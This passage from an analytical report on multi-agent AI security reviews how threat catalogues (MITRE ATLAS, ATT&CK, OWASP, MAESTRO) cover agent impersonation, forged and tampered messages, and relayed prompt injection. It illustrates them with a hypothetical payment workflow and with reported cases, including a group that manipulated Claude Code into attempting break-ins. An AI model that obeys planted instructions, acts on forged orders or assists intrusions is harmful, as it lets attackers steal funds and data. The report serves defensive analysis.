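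| Google ADK | First attack in a replica; second shown in a video | Other people had tried to inject instructions into the repository's agents |
| Protocol pivoting | On systems connected with the named organisations | None reported |

The ADK repository comes closest to a record of real attacks. Before Lisichkin's report, another researcher had got the public agent to post a harmless test phrase. Lisichkin also sent Google a log of other people's injection attempts. So outsiders were probing Google's agents, but there is no sign that any of them reached the more powerful one.

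SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta* describes the best-known attacks on agents as research demonstrations, but cites a Google study from April 2026 that found prompt injections in public web pages. Malicious attempts rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. This figure covers text that attackers had published for any model to read, and doesn't show how often a model obeyed the text or passed it on to another agent.

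Lists of incidents may include demonstrations. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards that includes the ADK case. OECD's *AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python* (2026) treats the flaws as a breach of obligations to protect intellectual property, although the attacker was a researcher who reported them to Google. Counting the monitor's entries would mix such tests with cases in which people lost data or money. A count of vulnerability numbers could instead be too low, because a vendor that considers a behaviour intended, as ServiceNow did with Now Assist, has little reason to request a number for it.

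Researchers also choose their targets. Lisichkin examined the ADK repository because his own software had flagged one of its agents as a promising target. If a researcher examines 200 systems and reports only the one that fails, readers may not be able to tell that he didn't pick it at random. Palo Alto Networks and AppOmni also sell products that guard against the attacks they describe, which gives them a reason to publish their most alarming results. Their findings can still be accurate, and ServiceNow's patch confirms that the impersonation flaw was real.

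A lack of known abuse also doesn't show that the attacks are rare. In Unit 42's demonstrations, the smuggled messages were visible only in a developer's view and in the agents' logs. In the Now Assist attack, an ordinary access log might show only an administrator's agents reading one ticket and editing another, which she was entitled to do. An investigator would need the messages between the agents and the text that prompted them to recognise the theft. Companies that don't keep these records could miss an attack. Syed's draft recommends that MCP servers log every use of a tool in a way that shows who was responsible.

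A simple calculation shows how much the logs matter. Suppose attackers have used one of these methods on 10 per cent of a certain kind of system, and the logs would reveal an attack 20 per cent of the time. If an investigator searches one system's logs and finds nothing, the probability that attackers have used the method there is

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9) ≈ 0.08

The empty search has lowered the probability of an attack only from 10 to about 8 per cent. If the logs would reveal an attack 90 per cent of the time, the same search would lower it to about 1 per cent. How strongly "no evidence of exploitation" suggests that a product was not attacked therefore depends on what its logs record.

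To estimate how common these attacks are, researchers would need logs of messages between agents from a large sample of companies, chosen without regard to how vulnerable their systems looked.

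## What the threat catalogues cover

Threat catalogues list known ways to attack a system, give each a name and a number, and suggest countermeasures. Shared names would make it easier for companies to pool their logs. Security teams use the catalogues to decide what to test and how to label an incident, so they can easily overlook an attack that has no entry.

Some critics say that ATLAS has no entry for attacks between agents. This is fairly easy to check because MITRE publishes the whole catalogue as a data file. Release 2026.07 of the file, *ATLAS* (2026), contains changes up to 31 July 2026, and there seems to have been no later release by November.

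### How ATLAS is built

MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. Both consist of tactics, which are the attacker's goals at each stage of an attack, and techniques, which are ways to achieve those goals. In the accounts office, stealing the orchestrator's token would serve the tactic Credential Access. Using the token to reach the payment agent would serve Lateral Movement, which means getting from one system to another.

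Fourteen of the 16 tactics in ATLAS have a counterpart in ATT&CK. The other two, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, date from May 2021 and reflect the catalogue's original focus on attacks against models. AI Model Access covers ways of gaining access to a model, from sending it queries to knowing its internals. AI Attack Staging covers preparations such as poisoning the model or training a copy to test attacks on.

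Each technique in MITRE ATLAS has a maturity rating. "Feasible" means researchers have shown it can work, "Demonstrated" means somebody has carried it out on a realistic system, and "Realized" means attackers have used it. Each technique also has one or more platform labels: Predictive AI, Generative AI, Agentic AI, or Enterprise, which covers the ordinary business systems around a model. *MITRE ATLAS explained*, the security company Vectra AI's guide to an earlier release, reports 84 techniques and 42 case studies.

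Each case study describes one attack and classes it as an exercise or an incident. In the first one listed, from 2020, a team at Palo Alto Networks built a model for detecting malware traffic and then altered its samples until the model missed them. Another early case more closely resembles the accounts office. Two people in China impersonated someone by deceiving the face-recognition model of a local tax system. They set up a shell company and sent out invoices through the system, which brought them 77 million dollars.

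### Agent techniques since October 2025

MITRE began adding agent techniques in earnest in October 2025. *Updates* (2025), the release note for that month, lists techniques for stealing credentials from an agent's configuration, finding out which tools an agent has, and using those tools to send data out. MITRE also renamed an older technique from LLM Plugin Compromise to AI Agent Tool Invocation. The creation dates in the data file show how the number of agent entries grew after that.

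| Created | Main additions on agents |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | Poisoning an agent's context; changing or discovering its configuration; taking data through its tools |
| October–November 2025 | Lateral Movement as a tactic; planting prompts through public-facing applications; poisoning data that an agent's tools fetch; mitigations on permissions and human approval |
| January 2026 | Deploying an agent inside the victim's systems; controlling the victim's own agent remotely |
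| March 2026 | Tool poisoning; rug pulls; inflating the reputation of a malicious component |
| June–July 2026 | Theft of session cookies; three sub-techniques of tool poisoning; publishing poisoned tools; altering the code that assembles a model's prompt |

These entries extend ATLAS beyond models and training data, so the older criticism that it covered only those is out of date. But most of the additions concern a single agent and what is attached to it, such as its memory, settings, tools and documents.

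Nearly every main technique that MITRE has added since March 2025 is numbered from AML.T0059 to AML.T0115. None of the techniques in this range describes a component that impersonates a particular agent, or a message attributed to an agent that did not send it. The newer sub-techniques under older numbers, which cover agent configuration files, agent tools and prompt construction, do not describe these attacks either.

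The 37 mitigations come closer, because several mention an agent's identity. MITRE advises companies to:

- record the agent's identity in logs;
- establish an identity for an agent that acts for a user, and retire the agent when nobody needs it;
- give a shared tool the identity, permissions and restrictions of the agent that calls it;
- authenticate operations on an agent's memory.

These measures apply between an agent and its user, tools, logs or memory, and none of them requires one agent to authenticate another. The closest is a mitigation on access to production models, which includes authentication at API endpoints. The payment agent's address is such an endpoint, so a developer who followed that advice would make the payment agent check who was calling it. The developer would still have no guidance to make the orchestrator check whether the payment agent was genuine.

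### The four cases in ATLAS

The table gives the nearest entries for each of the four cases, and the part of the attack that they leave out.

| Case | Nearest ATLAS entries | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | Impersonation (AML.T0073); Masquerading (AML.T0074); AI Agent Tool Poisoning (AML.T0110) | A program that another program accepts as a particular agent |
| Forged message | Use Alternate Authentication Material (AML.T0091); AI Agent Context Poisoning (AML.T0080); False RAG Entry Injection (AML.T0071) | An order under another agent's name |
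| Tampered message | Manipulate User LLM Chat History (AML.T0092); AI Agent Tool Poisoning (AML.T0110) | A change made between sender and receiver |
| Relayed injection | LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051); Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (AML.T0093); LLM Prompt Self-Replication (AML.T0061) | The step from an agent with few rights to one with more |

The Impersonation entry describes an attacker who poses as a trusted "person or organization" to persuade a victim, for instance by writing to staff as an executive or a supplier. It fits the invoice case only loosely. A thief who copied the invoice firm's agent card would be posing as an organisation, but would not need to persuade anyone, because the orchestrator's program accepted a signature without comparing the key with an approved list. Training staff to recognise suspicious emails would not have prevented that.

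The Masquerading entry fits the mechanism better. In July 2026 MITRE extended it to cover attackers who take over a name in a public registry after its owner has deleted or renamed it. Systems that still look up the old name fetch the attacker's file. A false card in an agent registry works in much the same way, and pinning an approved version is a similar remedy. But the entry covers stored artifacts such as model files. A false agent can keep up a conversation with its callers and collect their credentials, which a downloaded file cannot do.

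Tool poisoning comes closest if a rented agent counts as a tool. MITRE's definition includes "remotely hosted services" and covers any tool whose behaviour differs materially from the function it is trusted to perform. The dishonest agent in A2ASecBench, which multiplied every number by at least 100, would meet that description. The Runtime Response sub-technique covers tools that return deceptive data.

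Even on this generous reading, the entry covers messages in only one direction. The orchestrator calls the invoice reader and gets a result back, as it would from a tool. It also sends orders to the payment agent, but it is not a tool of that agent, so an order forged in the orchestrator's name cannot be a poisoned tool response. The gap is therefore widest for forged orders, and in the accounts office, orders are how payments get made.

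For attacks that use stolen credentials, the best match depends on how the attacker got in. If the attacker found the orchestrator's token in a log file, Application Access Token, a sub-technique of AML.T0091, accurately describes that step. It covers using stolen tokens to bypass the normal login and reach other systems. It leaves out that the attacker also gains the orchestrator's authority over every agent that takes orders from it.

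An attacker can write to a shared log under the orchestrator's name without a token. MITRE's entry on context poisoning includes a sub-technique for conversation threads. Its example is a Slack channel in which one participant, writing under their own name, posts a malicious message that affects how an agent treats the other participants. The fix for that attack is to limit what the agent does in response to messages from untrusted participants. Forged log entries need a different fix, which is to stop components from choosing their own sender names.

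In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program fetches documents and adds them to the model's context. The entry on False RAG Entry Injection describes hiding text inside one document so that the model takes it for a second, separate document, perhaps with a false author and date. This is almost exactly the trick of imitating the boundary between two log entries. If "document" were replaced with "message from another agent", the entry would describe a forged message in a single-program system. But a developer whose agents use no document database would probably skip it.

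The catalogue entries match tampering least closely. AML.T0092 covers attackers who edit a user's chat history to hide what they have done. A poisoned tool can change an outgoing email's recipient, but the company installed that tool itself. Neither entry covers an intruder at a gateway who rewrites a message between two honest agents, although that is the attack in Agent-in-the-Middle, MAST and MIRROR's tests. MITRE's recommended mitigations don't cover messages either, since its checksums are for AI artifacts and its signatures are for code.

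Relayed injection is the best covered of the four. MITRE names invoices among the documents in which attackers may plant instructions. It also describes self-replicating prompts, which can spread to other language models. That description only partly fits relayed injection, because a relayed instruction need not copy itself. The invoice reader might reword a planted sentence as a recommendation, and a search for copied text would not find it.

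In another entry, on poisoned tool data (AML.T0099), MITRE distinguishes four ways for hostile content to reach an agent: through a data source that a tool reads, a public-facing application, an attacker's website, or a tool that is itself malicious. None of these covers an injection relayed in a report from a misled peer agent.

This also affects MITRE's recommended countermeasure, which is to restrict an agent's tools once untrusted data enters its context. The invoice reader has read untrusted data, but the orchestrator has read only a report from another agent, so a developer who applied the advice to each agent separately could leave the orchestrator's tools unrestricted. The report itself has to be labeled "untrusted" when it is passed on, as in the data tracking that *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends.

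The platform labels add a practical difficulty. MITRE labels Impersonation, Masquerading, Valid Accounts and stolen access tokens "Enterprise", and none of them carries the label "Agentic AI". Context poisoning and tool poisoning do. A team that filters the file for agentic techniques will therefore lose the entries on identity, which are the ones it needs for a false agent. (The label for stolen session cookies is "Predictive AI", although the text mentions agents' control panels, so it may be a mistake.)

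### The case for a gap, and an error in it

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry body, argued in a draft gap analysis of March 2026 that ATLAS leaves out important parts of agent security, including lateral movement and command and control (sending orders to systems the attacker has already taken over).

ATLAS includes both Command and Control and Lateral Movement as tactics. Its data file dates the first to April 2024 and the second to 27 October 2025. MITRE may have published them later, but Vectra AI's guide also lists 16 tactics, the number that includes both. The draft is wrong on this point, perhaps because its writer used an old copy of the catalogue, which changes every few months.

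The error matters because an attack from one agent to another is a form of lateral movement. MITRE notes in its description of the tactic that agents are valuable targets because they often have more permissions than ordinary user accounts. One of the agent techniques from January 2026 covers attackers who use a victim's agent for command and control. So MITRE recognises in ATLAS that an attacker may want to reach a more powerful agent and may want to give it orders.

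A narrower version of the draft's argument still holds after the correction. A tactic describes only the attacker's aim, but a team also needs to know the method to test a system or investigate an incident. ATLAS lists these two aims as tactics but has no technique for either in which the attacker impersonates another agent, so its coverage is incomplete.

### Whether ATT&CK fills the gap

ATLAS was arguably meant to be used alongside other catalogues. Many of its entries, including those for Impersonation, Valid Accounts and stolen tokens, link to their counterparts in ATT&CK. ATT&CK has long covered attackers who place themselves between two systems (Adversary-in-the-Middle, T1557) and attackers who change data in transit (Transmitted Data Manipulation, T1565.002). Together, these two techniques describe the intruder at the gateway well.

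The best argument for this view is that forgery differs from attacks on the ML pipeline. A forged order would also work on ordinary payment software, so it belongs in the catalogue for ordinary software. A separate entry for every kind of receiver would make the catalogues harder to use without giving defenders new information. ATT&CK is already large enough, with 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in its section on business systems, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the note on version 20 of 13 October 2026.

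MITRE has copied many ordinary attack techniques into ATLAS because they matter to AI systems, among them credential dumping, process discovery and session cookie theft. Avoiding duplicates therefore doesn't explain why ATLAS leaves out interception, which is at least as relevant to a multi-agent system as process discovery.

ATT&CK covers the stolen token and the altered message almost completely, because those attacks happen in the network and the login system. It helps less when a program chooses a partner based on a false agent card, which is a description the partner supplies of itself, or when a model mistakes a line in a transcript for a message from another agent. An analyst could file the card under impersonation and the transcript line under data manipulation, but another analyst might reasonably classify them differently.

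Version 20 may have narrowed the difference. MITRE reports new "AI-focused and AI-enabled" techniques for business systems, along with a campaign in which attackers used AI to help break into Mexican government infrastructure. In an AI-enabled technique, the attacker uses AI, but the target need not be a company's own agents. The release summary doesn't mention agent identity or messages between agents, so it doesn't show whether the new techniques cover them.

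On balance, the opposing argument holds for tampering and for forgery with a stolen token, provided that the team uses both catalogues. It is weaker for false agents and for forged names inside one program. A developer who consults ATLAS because it is the catalogue for AI would also need to know that part of the answer is in the other catalogue, and ATLAS has no agent entry that refers to it.

### OWASP and MAESTRO

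Two other documents directly address messages between agents. The first is the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, released in December 2025 by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks. Its seventh entry, ASI07 (Insecure Inter-Agent Communication), covers agents that exchange messages without proper authentication or integrity checks, so that an attacker can intercept, fake, change or replay them. The entry therefore includes forged and tampered messages, and much of agent impersonation.

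ASI03, Identity and Privilege Abuse, covers agents that inherit or pass on more authority than a task needs, including the confused deputy. A relayed injection falls under two OWASP entries. The planted instruction belongs under ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack, and the next step, in which the genuine invoice reader gets a more powerful agent to act, belongs under ASI03. These entries lead to the right two remedies, which are making the invoice reader harder to mislead and limiting the actions its report can trigger.

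MAESTRO is a method for identifying threats, not a list of known attacks. Ken Huang published it through the CSA in February 2025, so the CSA has its own alternative to offer when it criticises ATLAS. MAESTRO divides an agent system into seven layers, from the underlying model up to the "agent ecosystem", where agents find and interact with one another. Teams using it look for threats within each layer and between layers. Impersonation and compromised agent registries appear in the top layer. Huang and Habler used MAESTRO to produce their list of threats to A2A.

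These documents do different work from ATLAS, which limits what a comparison can prove.

| Document | What one entry describes | False or altered messages between agents | Record of real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | Something an attacker does | Only through neighbouring entries | Maturity ratings and case studies |
| ATT&CK | Something an attacker does | Interception and altered data in general | Campaigns, groups and software |
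| OWASP Top 10 | A weakness in an application | Named in ASI07 | Examples, without a rating for each method |
| MAESTRO | A layer in which to look for threats | Named in the top layer | None built in |

OWASP's list is the better starting point for a developer designing the accounts office, because ASI07 leads directly to signatures and sender checks. An investigator recording the steps of a theft needs finer distinctions, because "insecure communication" describes the company's system in the same way whether the thief stole a token or took over a gateway.

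### A score for each framework

Nguyen and colleagues tried to measure such differences in the study they submitted to NIST in 2026. They scored 16 security frameworks, including ATLAS, on a three-point scale for each of the 193 threats to multi-agent systems on their list. The threats fall into nine categories, such as "Identity and Provenance" and "Trust Exploitation".

OWASP's work on agents had the highest overall coverage, at 65.3 per cent, and also ranked first for the design phase. A generative AI toolkit from the US defence department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office ranked first for development and operation. The categories with the lowest average scores were non-determinism (1.231), meaning that an agent may behave differently each time, and data leakage (1.340). Five threats received no coverage from any framework.

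Nguyen and colleagues also write that no framework covers the majority of any single category. That is hard to square with 65.3 per cent overall, because an average can't exceed all of the numbers that went into it. The scale may explain the discrepancy. Suppose that the three points are 1, 2 and 3, where 1 means no coverage, and that the percentage is the average score divided by 3. Then 65.3 per cent stands for an average of

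0.653 × 3 ≈ 1.96

which is just below 2, the score they set as the minimum to expect. On such a scale, a framework that covered nothing at all would still get 1 out of 3, or 33 per cent. Measured from no coverage to full coverage, the leader's result would be

(1.96 − 1) / (3 − 1) = 0.48

or 48 per cent. Both statements could then be true, but only if the leader scored almost equally in all nine categories. If this guess about the scale is right, "65.3 per cent coverage" makes the best framework look considerably better than it is.

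The list of threats causes larger problems because the prompts for the AI model that drafted it excluded risks that NIST's publications had already addressed for single models. Frameworks that concentrate on those risks were therefore bound to score badly. The scores can still show what a framework lacks, but not how much of multi-agent security it covers.

Some threats also overlap. Two items in the same category concern tools that run unseen behind inline suggestions, though the first also includes chat windows. A framework that doesn't cover these tools therefore loses marks twice. Other items, such as hijacked keyboard shortcuts in an approval window, have little to do with agents talking to each other, but they count as much as a forged order.

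The list of 193 threats began as about 1,700 candidates, and the last phase, a literature survey of the individual threats, was still under way when the paper appeared. The ranking is therefore a rough guide at best. OWASP's lead is plausible because it wrote its list for agents and included an entry on their communication, ASI07. That entry is better evidence for its lead than the 65.3 per cent figure.

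### What a missing entry changes

A missing entry in a threat catalogue matters because people who use the catalogue as a checklist may overlook the attack. An attack can work without being listed, and a payment agent that checks signatures is safe from an unsigned order whether or not ATLAS lists the attack.

Threat modelling based on ATLAS can miss forged messages. In a July 2026 mitigation, MITRE tells companies to set up a team to attack their own AI systems using ATLAS techniques. Suppose the accounts office tests all 40 techniques that apply to its system. It could accurately report complete coverage of those techniques without ever having sent the payment agent a forged order, and the finance director would probably assume that forged orders had been tested.

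As a safeguard, the same mitigation calls for the team to diagram the system's data flows and trust boundaries, consider identities and permissions, and report gaps in its threat model. A careful team would draw the connection from the orchestrator to the payment agent and ask what happens if someone other than the orchestrator uses it. The missing entry does the most harm to teams that skip the diagram and go straight to the list.

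Automated tests tend to follow the catalogue too. MITRE (2026) describes work on scripts that imitate attacks on AI systems and a plan to connect them to Caldera, its tool for running simulated attacks. The initial scenarios included prompt injection against company chatbots. MITRE also plans an AI agent that draws on a structured version of ATLAS. If a user asked it how someone might attack a payment agent, it would probably describe poisoned tools and planted prompts in more detail than false orders.

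When a catalogue has no entry for an attack, analysts file similar incidents under different labels. One might file a forged order as Impersonation, another as a stolen token and a third as context poisoning. Suppose 97 phishing emails and 3 cases involving false agents are reported as Impersonation in one year. If the false-agent cases tripled the next year while phishing stayed the same, the total would rise from 100 to 106, and anyone looking only at the totals would miss the tripling.

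Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, matched a year of attackers' misuse of Anthropic's models to ATT&CK. Their results cast doubt on the assumption that attackers who use a wider range of techniques are more dangerous. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) describes a state-sponsored group that manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, into attempting break-ins around the world with little human involvement. The group used 30 ATT&CK techniques across 13 tactics, about as many as numerous medium-risk attackers did.

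The group stood out because an AI system chained the steps together and decided what to do next. ATT&CK had labels for the individual steps, but in June 2026, before version 20, it had no technique for this use of AI, which was what made the operation dangerous. The AI was the attacker's own, so the case is only a parallel to forged messages between a victim's agents, but the same sort of information is lost when only the individual steps are labelled.

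ATLAS would also cover only part of the attack on Google's code repository. The planted text in the pull request fits Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application, and the stolen token fits the entries on credentials. ATLAS also lists a technique for finding out what triggers an agent. But it has no entry for the step that made the attack possible, in which one bot's comment was accepted as a trusted person's permission to start another bot, so a report would have to describe that step in free text.

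A company can work around this without waiting for MITRE by labelling the incident with the nearest entries from both catalogues and adding four facts: which agent the message claimed to come from, who really sent it, where it entered the system, and which check accepted it. With those facts, the company can tell the four cases apart and see what to repair.

A new ATLAS entry would be better because other companies could search for it. Limited evidence of real attacks should not rule it out, since MITRE rated poisoned tool responses only "Feasible" when it added them in July 2026, and researchers have shown more than that for false identities, including on ServiceNow's software. The entry would need to distinguish between a false agent, a forged message and a message altered in transit, and link to ATT&CK for interception. A mitigation might be more useful, since the current 37 don't include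 advice for developers to verify which agent sent an order before acting on it.
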